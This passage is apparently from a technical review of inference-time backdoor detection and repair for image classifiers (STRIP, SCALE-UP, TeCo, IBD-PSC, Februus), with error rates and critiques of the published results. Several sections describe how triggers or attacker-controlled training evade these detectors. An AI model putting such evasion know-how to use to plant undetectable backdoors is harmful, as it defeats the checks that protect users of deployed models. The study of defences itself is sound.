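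Split-conformal calibration, a standard way of choosing the rank, guarantees that the false rejection rate, averaged over possible calibration sets, does not exceed the target, provided that new clean inputs resemble those used for calibration. *IDEA* (2026) used it to adapt STRIP to GUI agents, AI systems that operate a computer through its screen. With 1,000 clean steps for calibration and a target of 1%, STRIP wrongly flagged 1.1% of another 1,000 clean steps. This is compatible with the guarantee, since the rate for a single calibration set can exceed the target. STRIP caught 93.7% of steps with a patch trigger, but at most 16.9% with any other kind of trigger.

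Public implementations differ in how they set the threshold. In BackdoorBench, a benchmark for backdoor attacks and defences, *detection_infer.strip* records the lowest and highest scores of clean samples and flags anything outside that range. This keeps false alarms rare, but a single odd clean image can pull the lower limit down too far. In one of Gao and colleagues' tests with a faint trigger, the lowest clean score was 0.0040 and the highest triggered score was 0.0172, so a threshold at the lowest clean score would have missed at least one triggered image. The normal formula gave a threshold of 0.1526 for a false rejection rate of 0.5%, which caught all the triggered images.

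In the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's open-source module *art.defences.transformer.poisoning*, the user sets a "false acceptance rate", which is 1% by default. The name is probably a mistake, since clean data can determine only the false rejection rate.

A single alarm is weak evidence that the model has a backdoor. Gao and colleagues conclude from a flagged input that the model is very likely backdoored, but the threshold is set to flag 1% of clean inputs even on a model without a backdoor. An alarm rate well above 1% would be better evidence, especially if most of the flagged inputs received the same label.

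### Results on three data sets

Gao and colleagues tested STRIP on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the GTSRB traffic-sign data set. For each combination of data set and trigger, they scored 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered inputs, using 100 blends per input. The backdoors worked on at least 99.86% of triggered inputs. The table gives the results at a false rejection rate of 1%. The calculated thresholds are μ − 2.33σ.

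| Data set and trigger | Mean clean score | Standard deviation | Calculated threshold | Reported threshold | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, nine-pixel square | 0.196 | 0.074 | 0.024 | 0.026 | 1.85% |
| MNIST, heart the size of the image | 0.189 | 0.071 | 0.024 | 0.0235 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, small trigger | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, large trigger | 1.11 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0% |
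| GTSRB, small trigger | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.081 | 0% |

The paper's abstract gives an overall false acceptance rate of less than 1% at this setting, which is true only as an average. The rate for the square trigger on MNIST was 1.85%, or 37 of the 2,000 triggered digits, so the paper's statement that a 1% false rejection rate "always" keeps false acceptance below 1% is wrong. Its comparison with other methods gives an average of 0.46%, which matches the mean of the four MNIST and CIFAR-10 rates (one of 1.85% and three of zero).

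Raising the false rejection rate to 3% lowered the false acceptance rate for the square to 0.75%. With the heart, lowering the false rejection rate from 1% to 0.5% raised the false acceptance rate from zero to 1.5%. The threshold fell from 0.0235 to 0.0057, and 30 triggered digits had scores between the two.

On CIFAR-10, the scores of clean and triggered images did not overlap. With the small trigger, the highest triggered score was less than a hundred-millionth of a bit, and the lowest clean score was 0.029 bits. With the large trigger, the figures were 0.005 and 0.092. The paper reports 0% for both error rates, which a defender could get by using the lowest clean score as the threshold. But a sample of 2,000 with no errors is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.15%.

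The MNIST network was very small, with about 81,000 parameters. When Gao and colleagues trained an eight-layer network on the same data, the false acceptance rate for the square fell from 1.85% to zero at the same false rejection rate. They saw the same tendency on CIFAR-10, where STRIP missed 0.6% of triggered images on a shallow network that classified only about 70% of clean images correctly. They suggest that larger networks memorise the trigger more firmly and react more strongly when blending disturbs a clean image.

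Some of the triggered images that STRIP missed were harmless. Of ten that passed the test on the shallow network, only four were classified as "horse", the target class. The trigger failed on the other six, three of which got their correct labels. The false acceptance rate counts all ten as errors, so it somewhat overstates the danger.

The follow-up tested whether the blending images must come from the same kind of data as the inputs. Gao and colleagues blended CIFAR-10 photographs with traffic signs and vice versa, and tested the blends on networks of 20 and 44 layers. The false acceptance rate was 0% in every case. A defender can therefore use unrelated pictures for blending, but still needs clean inputs from the model's own task to set the threshold.

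### Large, faint and multiple triggers

Some defences look for a small region that controls the prediction, so a large trigger can evade them. STRIP does not locate the trigger, so the trigger's size matters only if it affects how well the trigger works after blending. The Hello Kitty overlay still worked after blending. The highest entropy among triggered images was 0.0024, just below the lowest clean entropy of 0.0035. The gap is small because a few clean images also had entropy close to zero. A threshold that allowed a few false alarms would normally leave a wider margin above the triggered images.

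Gao and colleagues also tested the small CIFAR-10 trigger at transparency levels from 50% to 90%, training a separate network for each level. At 90%, people can barely see the trigger, but the attack still succeeded 99.93% of the time. With a false rejection rate of 0.5%, STRIP missed 0.10% of the triggered images at that level and none at the others. The paper describes this as detection improving when the trigger becomes more visible, but the difference is only two images out of 2,000.

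A faint trigger probably survives blending because the poisoned training images contained the transparent trigger, so the network had to learn to detect it at that strength in an ordinary photograph. Blending weakens the trigger further, but it also weakens the photograph that competes with it.

Two further tests put ten triggers, each a different digit pattern, into one CIFAR-10 network. In the first test, every trigger had its own target class. All ten worked on 100% of images, and STRIP separated clean and triggered images completely for most classes. The worst result was a false acceptance rate of 0.1% for "airplane" at a false rejection rate of 0.5%. In the second test, all ten triggers had the same target class, and STRIP made no errors with any of them.

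STRIP compares each input with clean inputs, so unlike SCAn and Beatrix, it doesn't need unpoisoned classes as a standard. Whether the triggers share a target also makes no difference, because each triggered image contains only one trigger and the prediction for that image stays constant.

### Retests by other researchers

All the triggers in these experiments worked almost every time, which makes STRIP's task easier. Gao and colleagues also tested a public backdoored network, trained by others, whose trigger was four white pixels. Its attack success rate was 97.44%. STRIP let through 7.30% of the triggered inputs at a false rejection rate of 3%, and 5.95% at a rate of 5%. The trigger failed on 2.56% of inputs, so even if STRIP let all of those through, at least 4.7% of triggered inputs fooled the network and escaped detection at the 3% setting.

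The researchers reply that an attacker gains little by making a backdoor less reliable. An attacker who doesn't need a high success rate could instead compute a universal adversarial patch, a pattern that misleads a model on many different images without tampering with the model or its training data. This argument is less convincing for a backdoor that works 97% of the time, since that is still reliable.

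Independent tests have given mixed results, even for fixed triggers. *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (2023) reimplemented STRIP from the official code with 100 blends per input. The table shows STRIP's results for a patch trigger and a blended trigger, using the best threshold for each case. The paper seems to have swapped the names of the two error rates, since its "false rejection rate" and its rate of rejected triggered images add up to 100%. The columns here therefore follow the definitions used above.

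| Data set | Patch: false rejection rate | Patch: false acceptance rate | Blended: false rejection rate | Blended: false acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 37% | 15% | 38% | 26% |
| GTSRB | 24% | 8% | 22% | 8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 25% | 12% | 36% | 20% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 14% | 29% | 14% | 8% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 2% | 4% | 13% | 12% |

The first four rows come from the same type of residual network, and the last comes from a larger one. On CIFAR-10, these results differ sharply from the original ones. Part of the reason may be that the patch attack succeeded 95.02% of the time in these tests, compared with 100% in the original tests. That difference cannot explain the results for the blended trigger, which succeeded 99.71% of the time, or the high rate of false alarms on clean images.

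A misunderstanding of the method is also unlikely, because the retest followed the official code, which had earned Gao and colleagues a badge for reusable software when the paper was published. The clean images must have scored much closer to the triggered ones than in the original tests, but the published error rates do not show why. The network and its training could both affect how confidently it classifies blended images.

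Yet *NCCR* (2025) found STRIP almost perfect against patch triggers. With a 34-layer network, STRIP scored 0.988 out of 1 on CIFAR-10 and 0.980 on GTSRB. Its scores for a blended trigger were much lower, at 0.742 and 0.706, which again contrasts with the perfect result for Hello Kitty. The retests confirm that STRIP can detect fixed triggers, but they don't support expecting the original error rates in general. A defender can check in advance whether the entropy scores of clean inputs cluster near zero, which would leave little room for a threshold.

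### How many blends to use and what they cost

Each additional blend requires another run of the model, so the defender wants N to be as small as possible. Gao and colleagues suggest increasing N step by step until the standard deviation of the clean scores, which falls at first, levels off. This procedure requires no triggered inputs.

The reason is that the score is an average over random blends. If σ₀² is the variance between the images' long-run average scores, and s² is the typical variance between single blends of one image, the variance of the clean scores is

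σ² = σ₀² + s²/N.

Only the second term shrinks as N grows. Suppose σ is 0.30 with 100 blends, as on CIFAR-10, and the entropy of single blends of an image has a standard deviation of 0.8 bits, a value chosen here for illustration. With 10 blends, σ would rise to about 0.38, and the threshold for a 1% false rejection rate would drop from 0.27 to 0.08. The test would still catch triggered images with scores near zero, but those with scores between 0.08 and 0.27 would pass.

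For the small trigger on GTSRB, about 10 blends were enough to separate all clean inputs from all triggered ones. On a 20-layer network, making the 10 blends took 0.1 milliseconds and running the model on them took 6.025 milliseconds, for a total of 6.125. An ordinary prediction took 4.63 milliseconds, and the paper describes the check as taking 1.32 times as long. If the two run one after the other, the user waits 10.755 milliseconds, 2.32 times as long as without STRIP.

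The error rates in the table of original results, however, come from 100 blends, while the short running time was measured with fewer. If the time grew in proportion to the number of blends, 100 blends would take about 61 milliseconds. It should grow more slowly on hardware that processes many images at once, and Gao and colleagues point out that the blends can run in parallel on several copies of the model. Adversarial Robustness Toolbox uses 20 blends by default.

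Whether the delay matters depends on the application. A face-recognition system at a door can wait another 60 milliseconds, but *When the World Lies* found even eight blends impractical for real-time control, where the system has to choose a new action at every step. To reduce computation, another version in the paper blends the frames' internal representations and compares the blended representations directly, without running the planner on each blend. This version also reached an AUROC of 1.00 on the patch trigger but, unlike the original test, it needs access to the model's internals.

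## Where the blending test fails and what has been tried instead

STRIP assumes that the trigger works whatever else is in the picture, that it still works when blending dilutes it, and that nobody has trained the model to give clean and triggered inputs similar entropy. Researchers have built backdoors that break each of these assumptions. They have also proposed tests that replace blending with other changes to the input or the model, including SCALE-UP, TeCo and IBD-PSC.

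### Triggers that work only on some classes

Gao and colleagues also ran STRIP on the CIFAR-10 model described earlier, whose source-specific trigger works on seven of the ten classes. They scored 2,000 clean images and 2,000 triggered images from the source classes, and the entropy distributions of the two groups differed visibly. A defender could look for the trigger among inputs with extremely low entropy. But Gao and colleagues conclude that STRIP appears ineffective against such triggers, because a defender normally has no triggered examples to compare with clean ones.

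That reasoning is odd, since STRIP never needs triggered examples to set its threshold. Gao and colleagues could have applied the usual threshold and counted the misses, but the paper gives no error rates for this test.

The test was probably also mild. Seven of the ten classes were source classes, so about 70% of randomly drawn blending images also showed a source class, and most blends contained only classes on which the trigger works. If only one of GTSRB's 43 traffic signs were the source class, nearly every blend would include a sign on which the trigger has no effect. Tang and colleagues, who designed SCAn with source-specific triggers in mind, list STRIP among the defences these triggers defeat.

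Gao and colleagues argue that an attacker with such narrow aims would do better with an adversarial example, an image altered to mislead a model that nobody has tampered with. The argument makes sense for an attacker who wants to fool the model on one image, but it is less convincing for a trigger that works on seven classes out of ten, because the attacker can put the same mark on any image from those classes without computing anything new.

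### Triggers that blending weakens

Do, Harikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Effective and Robust Neural Trojan Defenses via Input Filtering*, tested STRIP against five kinds of trigger. Like Gao and colleagues, they used 100 blends per input and up to 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images. The first attack placed 20 small patches at random positions. The second laid random noise over the whole image at 10% strength, and the third did the same with one of five photographs. The fourth used a different trigger for each image, and the fifth warped the image. Every backdoor worked on at least 98.7% of triggered test images. The fourth data set, CelebA, contains celebrity faces, which the researchers sorted into eight classes.

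The table shows the percentage of triggered images that STRIP missed at false rejection rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, in that order.

| Trigger | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches | 88.45 / 64.40 / 36.25 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 1.05 / 0.20 / 0 | 17.50 / 11.20 / 7.70 |
| Noise overlay | 13.95 / 0 / 0 | 10.35 / 2.35 / 0.95 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 33.80 / 19.80 / 14.70 |
| Photograph overlay | 16.40 / 0.05 / 0 | 99.45 / 97.30 / 95.75 | 79.20 / 58.30 / 44.75 | 75.75 / 62.35 / 54.45 |
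| Sample-specific | 99.95 / 99.80 / 99.15 | 99.55 / 97.90 / 96.20 | 99.85 / 98.80 / 97.15 | 1.90 / 1.20 / 1.00 |
| Warp | 99.85 / 97.55 / 92.40 | 100 / 99.25 / 96.90 | 99.50 / 96.00 / 91.65 | 99.80 / 98.55 / 96.20 |

Flagging inputs at random would miss 99%, 95% and 90% of the triggered images at these settings. On CIFAR-10, STRIP missed more than that against photographs, sample-specific triggers and warps.

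The paper's main text describes STRIP as effective against overlaid photographs, but the table in its appendix supports this only for MNIST. The result also seems to conflict with Gao and colleagues' success against the Hello Kitty overlay. Their overlay was stronger, at 30% rather than 10%, which may explain part of the difference. It can't explain all of it, because STRIP caught most of the noise overlays on CIFAR-10 at 10%. Do and colleagues note that random noise contains many distinct patterns, some of which survive when a picture covers the rest. A photograph probably contains fewer distinct patterns.

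STRIP still worked poorly when the noise was much stronger. Do and colleagues suspect that a triggered image then looks like plain noise. Blending it with a clean picture only makes that picture noisier, and the network still recognises what the picture shows.

On CIFAR-10, Guo, Li and colleagues (2023) measured STRIP's AUROC in *SCALE-UP* as 0.475 for a warp and 0.498 for a sample-specific trigger, no better than chance. The sample-specific attack altered only training data, so STRIP can fail even when the attacker doesn't control training. *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* reports AUROCs of 0.395 and 0.364 for the same two kinds of attack, and 0.283 for the sample-specific attack that Do and colleagues tested.

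If blending simply switched the trigger off, the AUROC would be about 0.5, because the blend would look like any other mixture of two pictures. Values far below 0.5 mean that triggered images usually get higher entropy than clean ones. Perhaps remnants of the trigger still give the target class some probability, so the network divides its probability among three classes instead of two. The defender can't fix this by flagging high entropy instead, because the test would then miss the patches that STRIP catches now.

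STRIP's performance depends on the network as well as the trigger. On 200 ImageNet classes, its AUROC for the sample-specific attack that it handled worst on CIFAR-10 was 0.421 with a large residual network and 0.944 with a Swin transformer. For the warp, it rose from 0.584 to 0.726. STRIP also detected almost all the sample-specific triggers on Do and colleagues' CelebA network. In such cases, the network may have learned to react to the triggers' general look, which can survive blending, rather than to the exact match between a trigger and its image.

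### Models trained to equalise entropy

Gao and colleagues built a model with similar entropy for clean and triggered inputs, but it was still detectable because the entropy for clean images was above 3 bits, far higher than usual and close to the maximum for ten classes. They saw the same sign on GTSRB. However, they tried only one way of equalising the entropy, so a model without this sign could still have a backdoor. An attacker who runs the training has more ways to manipulate entropy than one who can only add data.

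### SCALE-UP: multiplying the pixel values

Guo and colleagues replaced blending with a change that brings in no second picture. SCALE-UP takes pixel values between 0 and 1, multiplies all of them by a factor such as 3, 5, 7, 9 or 11, and cuts off anything above 1. It then measures how many of these brighter copies keep the label of the original:

SPC(x) = (copies with the same label as x) / (all copies).

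The method flags an input if this share, the scaled prediction consistency, exceeds a threshold. Its basic version requires no clean images, and it needs only the model's labels, whereas STRIP needs probabilities.

SCALE-UP builds on an earlier finding that a brighter trigger works at least as well as the original. The defender doesn't know where the trigger is, so SCALE-UP brightens the whole image. On a clean CIFAR-10 network, confidence in the original label fell for both clean and triggered images as the brightening factor increased. On backdoored networks, it fell for clean images but stayed fairly stable for triggered ones.

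Guo and colleagues also give a theorem in which they model the network as a kernel regression, which predicts a weighted average of the training labels and gives nearby examples more weight. As the number of poisoned samples approaches the number of clean ones, this model assigns every brightened copy of a triggered image to the target class. Real attacks poison far less data, so the theorem explains little about them, and the experiments are better evidence. With a patch trigger at a poisoning rate of 0.4%, the attack succeeded less than 70% of the time, yet SCALE-UP reached an AUROC above 0.95 on the triggered images on which the attack succeeded. Over all triggered images, including those on which the attack failed, the AUROC stayed above 0.8.

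Across six attacks, SCALE-UP without clean data averaged 0.928 on CIFAR-10 and 0.905 on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 0.758 and 0.745 for STRIP. Almost all of the gain came from triggers that aren't patches. On Tiny-ImageNet, STRIP did slightly better against all three patch attacks. SCALE-UP scored lowest on both data sets, at 0.816 and 0.763, against a clean-label attack that adds a faint pattern over the whole image.

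With five copies, the score can take only six values. The strictest rule flags an image only if all five copies keep its label, so the false rejection rate can't go below the share of clean images for which this happens. That share varies between classes because brightening changes the label more often in some classes than in others. A second version of the method uses clean images of each class, 100 in the experiments, to correct for this, but it raised the averages only to 0.933 and 0.909.

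Capping pixel values at 1 causes a more basic problem. *IBD-PSC* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2024) points out that black and white pixels don't change, whatever the scaling factor. A clean image made up mostly of such pixels therefore keeps its label, and the test wrongly flags it. Other images turn largely white, which hides a white trigger.

The same thing could happen to the brown pixel in the running example. Suppose its red, green and blue values are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. Multiplying them by 3 gives 1, 0.6 and 0.3, which is orange. Multiplying by 11 brings all three to 1, along with every other value in the picture above about 0.09, so the trigger becomes a white pixel on a mostly white image. Unless the network has also learned to react to an orange or white pixel, it may stop labelling the marked car "cat", and the car would then pass as clean.

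Guo and colleagues found that an attacker who controls the training can defeat SCALE-UP, with an AUROC of 0.467, but that adding slight random noise to the inputs then made the backdoor much less effective. SCALE-UP added about 5% to the time of an ordinary prediction, assuming hardware that processes all the copies at once. The amount of computation still grows with the number of copies.

### TeCo: comparing different kinds of damage

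Blending and brightening both look for labels that remain suspiciously stable. TeCo, short for "test-time corruption robustness consistency evaluation", looks for uneven stability. It works as follows:

1. Record the label that the model gives the input.
2. Damage the image in one way, for instance with random noise, at severities from 1 to 5. Note the lowest severity at which the label changes, or 6 if it never does.
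3. Repeat this for all 15 types of damage in a standard collection.
4. Compute the standard deviation of the 15 numbers, and flag the input if it exceeds a threshold.

Suppose there were only four types of damage. A clean image might lose its label at severities 3, 4, 3 and 4, which gives a standard deviation of 0.5. A triggered image might lose its label at 1, 6, 6 and 1, because two types of damage destroy the trigger immediately and the other two leave it intact. Both images have an average of 3.5, but the triggered image's standard deviation is 2.5.

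The method assumes that the network recognises ordinary objects by many clues that degrade at similar rates, while its response to the trigger is a shortcut that some kinds of damage break easily. A trigger that survived all 15 types of damage would get fifteen 6s, and one that always failed at the lowest severity would get fifteen 1s. Both sets of scores have a standard deviation of zero, so both triggers would pass as clean. STRIP would be more likely to catch the first trigger, so the two tests could complement each other.

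*Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* tested TeCo against seven attacks on five data sets and four networks, with 10% of the training data poisoned. TeCo averaged an AUROC of 0.943, and its scores varied much less between attacks than STRIP's. But against the patch trigger on CIFAR-10 with MobileViT, a small transformer, TeCo scored 0.682 and STRIP scored 0.736. A frequency detector scored 0.989 in the same test without querying the suspect model. It was trained on clean images to recognise the traces that added marks leave in an image's fine patterns. Against warps with the same network, however, it scored only 0.510, compared with 0.913 for TeCo.

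TeCo needs no clean images to compute its score, but a defender who has none must guess the threshold. With a fixed threshold of 1, accuracy averaged 79% and ranged from 65% to 92% across groups of networks and data sets. The TeCo paper says this still beats STRIP at its best threshold, but the comparison is unfair because it sets TeCo's accuracy against STRIP's AUROC and F1 scores, which measure different things. A defender with even a modest set of held-out clean images would do better to use them to set the threshold, as STRIP does.

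This test takes a lot of computation. If no label ever changes, the model has to classify 75 damaged copies of one image, while 10 blends were enough for STRIP on one GTSRB trigger. Stopping at a lower severity saves time, and the average AUROC over five such limits was still between 0.868 and 0.975, depending on the data set and type of network.

The researchers also tested attackers who control the training and know about TeCo. On CIFAR-10, TeCo's AUROC against a sample-specific attack fell to 0.591, while the backdoor still worked 91.7% of the time and clean accuracy dropped by about three percentage points. The researchers stress that evading TeCo weakens the attack, but in this case the loss was small. The same attack was less successful at evading TeCo on GTSRB and CIFAR-100, where the AUROC stayed above 0.91.

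### IBD-PSC: amplifying the model

Hou and colleagues avoid the limit on pixel values by changing the model and leaving the image alone. IBD-PSC amplifies batch normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside a network in a convenient range. Such a layer turns a value a into

b = γ(a − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the layer's inputs, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and γ and β come from training. Multiplying γ and β by 1.5 makes b exactly 1.5 times as large. Unlike a pixel, b has no upper limit.

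The defender makes several versions of the model, amplifying a few layers near the output in the first and adding earlier layers in each later one. Hou and colleagues start near the output because previous studies found that complicated triggers often show up in the deeper layers. The defender chooses how many layers to amplify by checking how the changes affect the model's results on a few clean images.

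To test an input, IBD-PSC takes the label from the original model and averages the probabilities that the altered versions of the model give to that label. A high average is suspicious. In experiments with a patch, a warp and a physical trigger on CIFAR-10, Hou and colleagues amplified more and more of the network's 20 normalisation layers. The average confidence hardly changed for triggered images but fell for clean ones. In a network without a backdoor, it fell at almost the same rate for triggered and clean images.

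One explanation comes from a theorem showing that, if the features follow a mixture of normal distributions, a backdoored network assigns every feature vector beyond a certain length to the target class. Amplification lengthens the vectors, so clean images eventually change label, while triggered images are already in the target class and keep theirs. The theorem covers only one amplified layer. In practice, amplifying one layer gave unstable results and could require an unreasonably large factor, so the method amplifies several layers slightly.

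Taken literally, the theorem also implies false alarms on clean images from the backdoor's target class. If amplification pushes every image towards "cat", real cats keep that label just as marked cars do. The defender should therefore check the false rejection rate for each class separately, because a low overall rate could hide the loss of most inputs from one class.

Hou and colleagues tested IBD-PSC against 13 attacks and report that it was effective and resisted attempts to evade it. The method needs full access to the model, so customers who can only query someone else's model can't use it. It also needs batch normalisation, which most transformers don't have.

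### Comparing the new tests

The SCALE-UP and TeCo papers both report tests of STRIP on CIFAR-10 with residual networks, and they have three kinds of attack in common. The table gives the AUROCs, with SCALE-UP represented by the version that uses no clean data.

| Trigger | STRIP, tested with SCALE-UP | SCALE-UP | STRIP, tested with TeCo | TeCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.989 | 0.971 | 0.790 | 0.911 |
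| Warp | 0.475 | 0.918 | 0.395 | 0.915 |
| Sample-specific | 0.498 | 0.945 | 0.364 | 0.868 |

SCALE-UP and TeCo both detect warps and sample-specific triggers that STRIP misses, and the difference is too large to be explained by the details of the experiments. It is unclear which of the two is better, because STRIP's score for the patch differs by 0.2 between the papers, more than any difference between SCALE-UP and TeCo in the table.

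The AUROC also makes all these methods look more useful than they might be in practice, because it averages over all thresholds. A defender who can reject only 1% of clean inputs needs to know how many triggered inputs get through at that threshold, which Do and colleagues' table shows. Two detectors with an AUROC of 0.92 can differ greatly in how many they let through.

Researchers still use STRIP, and in 2026 they adapted it to GUI agents and world models. It remains a reasonable choice for detecting a visible patch trigger when the model returns probabilities.

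Source-specific triggers remain the larger gap, because none of the attacks in the main comparisons for SCALE-UP and TeCo used one. Both tests might handle them better than STRIP, since a brightened or slightly blurred car is still a car and contains no ship or truck that could disable the trigger. But strong brightening can erase the car, and a trigger that needs the car would then fail.

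## Februus: cutting out the trigger with Grad-CAM and repainting the gap

STRIP and the tests that followed it can flag an input but can't repair it. Februus, by Doan and colleagues, uses Grad-CAM to find the region most important for the prediction and covers it with a grey box. A second network repaints the covered region to match its surroundings, and the original model then classifies the repaired image.

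In the running example, Februus would cut out the brown pixel and a little of the car around it, then repaint the hole to match the rest of the car. Nothing left in the image would then trigger the answer "cat". Doan and colleagues did not test a trigger this small.

Februus cuts and repaints every input without checking whether it contains a trigger, so a clean picture of a cat loses whatever contributed most to the label "cat", perhaps the face. The repair therefore has to work on clean images as well as triggered ones.

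### How Grad-CAM finds the region

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced Grad-CAM to explain the predictions of convolutional networks. Like Beatrix, Grad-CAM works with the grids of values that a layer's channels produce. It uses the last convolutional layer because the fully connected layers after it don't preserve the locations of objects in the image.

1. Run the image through the network and take the score y of the predicted class, before the network converts its scores into probabilities.
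2. For every value in every grid, compute the gradient of y, which is how fast the score would rise if that value rose slightly.
3. Average the gradients over each grid. This gives channel k the weight α_k = (1/Z) Σ ∂y/∂A_k(i, j), where A_k is the channel's grid, the sum runs over all its cells (i, j), and Z is the number of cells.
4. Multiply each grid by its weight, add up the results, and set negative values to zero. The heat map is L = max(0, Σ α_k A_k).

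Februus then scales the heat map to values between 0 and 1 and removes the parts of the image where the map exceeds a threshold.

Suppose the last layer has two channels, each a two-by-two grid. The first channel is 4 in the upper right cell and 0 elsewhere, and the second is 1 everywhere. If the gradients for the first channel are 0.2, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, its weight is their average, 0.5. Let the weight of the second channel be −0.2.

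| Cell | First channel × 0.5 | Second channel × (−0.2) | Sum | Negative values set to 0 | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Upper right | 2 | −0.2 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1 |
| Lower left | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower right | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.7, Februus would remove the upper right quarter of the image and nothing else.

Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative values because these probably belong to other classes in the picture. When they kept the negative values, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the class in question. Dropping them should help with the marked car, since its wheels and windscreen are evidence against "cat" and would get negative values.

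The scaling always sets the largest value to 1, so part of every image exceeds any threshold below 1, and Februus removes that part.

Doan and colleagues' formula for the weights is confusing because its index runs over layers. Their text refers only to the last convolutional layer, and grids from different layers often have different sizes, so they can't be added directly. The index must therefore stand for the channels of that last layer.

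The heat map is coarse because it has only as many cells as the grids it comes from, which is 14 by 14 for the VGG networks in Selvaraju and colleagues' experiments. Doan and colleagues' layer lists imply a map of 8 by 8 cells for their CIFAR-10 network and 4 by 4 for their GTSRB network. The images in both sets are 32 pixels wide, so one cell covers 4 by 4 pixels of a CIFAR-10 photograph and 8 by 8 pixels of a traffic sign.

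Grad-CAM also often located objects wrongly. Selvaraju and colleagues kept the parts of the map above 15% of its maximum, drew a box around the largest connected piece, and compared it with the object's true position in ImageNet photographs. The network chose the wrong class for 30.38% of the images, and either the class or the box was wrong for 56.51%. By these figures, the box was wrong for about 38% of the photographs that the network classified correctly. Februus has an easier task because it only has to remove enough of the trigger to stop it from working, and a trigger that determines the label by itself should produce a strong peak.

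### Choosing how much to cut

A lower threshold is more likely to remove the whole trigger, but it also removes more of the rest of the image. Since the defender has no triggered images to test, Doan and colleagues choose the threshold from clean accuracy alone. They run held-out clean images through both stages of Februus and pick the setting that removes the largest region while accuracy falls by less than two percentage points. The defender does this once for each task.

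The resulting thresholds were 0.7 for CIFAR-10 and VGGFace2 (face photographs), 0.8 for GTSRB, and 0.5 for BTSR (Belgian traffic signs). The procedure finds only how much cutting the task can tolerate. It doesn't involve the trigger, so it can't ensure that the cut is big enough to remove one. A better repainting network allows larger cuts, because the model can still classify the repainted clean images correctly.

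Doan and colleagues advertise Februus as a defence that needs no costly labelled data, and in their comparison with other methods they list STRIP as needing it. This is misleading, because STRIP needs no labels, while Februus sets its threshold by measuring accuracy on labelled images. A defender without labels could probably set the threshold by counting how often the model's prediction for a clean image stays the same after the repair.

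### Why the gap needs repainting

When Doan and colleagues left the grey box in place, accuracy dropped by as much as 10%. Part of the drop must come from the missing content, since the box covers the region that mattered most for the prediction.

The box itself also seems to do harm. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) examined the practice of hiding parts of an image to find out which ones a model relies on. In one example, convolutional networks gave the wrong class when a small portion of the picture was masked, no matter which portion it was. The networks seemed to rely on the pattern of the mask instead of what was still visible. A grey rectangle is unlike anything in ordinary photographs, and a network that has never seen one during training can react to it unpredictably, so it is a poor replacement for a trigger.

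Repainting removes the rectangle and restores some of the content. The repainted region doesn't have to match what was behind the trigger, as long as it is plausible enough for the model to recognise the rest of the picture. If a sticker covers the middle of a stop sign, the red surface and octagonal outline may be enough for the model to recognise it.

### Training the repainting network

The repainting network is a generative adversarial network (GAN). Its generator fills in gaps and trains against discriminators, which learn to tell the generator's output from real images. Doan and colleagues train the GAN on unlabelled images in which they cover regions of random size and position with grey. The original images show what each gap should contain. Randomizing the masks prepares the generator to fill the gap left by a trigger whose size and position are unknown in advance.

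The first part of the generator's loss compares the painted pixels with the original ones:

L_rec = average of ‖M · (G(x, M) − x)‖².

Here x is the original image, G(x, M) is the generator's version of it, and M is 1 inside the gap and 0 outside, so only the painted region counts.

On its own, this loss favours blurry results. Suppose the gap is on the side of a car, and the hidden part is red in half of all similar pictures and blue in the other half. The fill with the lowest average squared error is a purple that appears in none of them. The discriminators penalise this because a purple patch on a red car is easy to recognise as filled in.

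Each discriminator D gives an image a score, and its training pushes the scores of real images up and those of painted ones down by minimising

L_D = average D(painted) − average D(real) + λ · average (‖∇D‖ − 1)².

The last term, which uses mixtures of real and painted images, keeps D's score from changing too abruptly between similar images. This makes training more stable and helps ensure that the generator always gets a signal it can learn from.

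Februus uses two discriminators. One judges the whole image and can notice that a patch of perfectly good fur has the wrong colour for this cat. The other sees only the region inside the gap, where a slight blur that would hardly matter in the whole picture becomes conspicuous. The generator's full loss is

L = L_rec − γ · (average D_whole(painted) + average D_patch(painted)),

where γ sets how much the discriminators' opinion counts. The formulas that Doan and colleagues published omit the square in L_rec and reverse the sign of the discriminator terms in one place, but their explanation matches the version given here.

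In each round, the discriminators train for several steps, then the generator trains for one. The classifier isn't used in this training, so the generator learns to paint plausible content but not to preserve the label. Doan and colleagues suggest that rewarding the generator when the classifier labels the repainted image correctly could improve the repair, though this would require labelled data.

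The gaps the generator fills in training also differ from those it fills in use. Training gaps are at random positions, and many cover unimportant background that is easy to continue. On a clean image in use, the gap always covers the region most important for the label. If a speed-limit sign loses its first digit, for example, the generator can infer from the red ring and the remaining zero that a digit belongs there, but not whether it should be a 3, a 5 or an 8.

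More recent defences often use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Some of these defences process the whole image without first looking for a trigger. *SemPurify* (2026) notes that ZIP, which restores images this way, can still alter fine visual details.

### Results on four data sets

Doan and colleagues poisoned four data sets at a rate of 10%, although they found that 1% was enough for the attack to succeed 100% of the time. The CIFAR-10 trigger was a flower of 8 by 8 pixels, about 6% of the picture. The trigger on the German signs of GTSRB was a Post-it note. On the Belgian signs, it was a sticker of 32 by 32 pixels, which covered about 2% of a picture 224 pixels wide. For the faces, they used a tattoo and small flags worn on a shirt. All these triggers could exist as physical objects, but in the tests the researchers added them to the images digitally.

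Every backdoor worked on 100% of triggered images before the defence. The table shows the accuracy of the poisoned models on clean images with and without Februus, and their results on triggered images with Februus.

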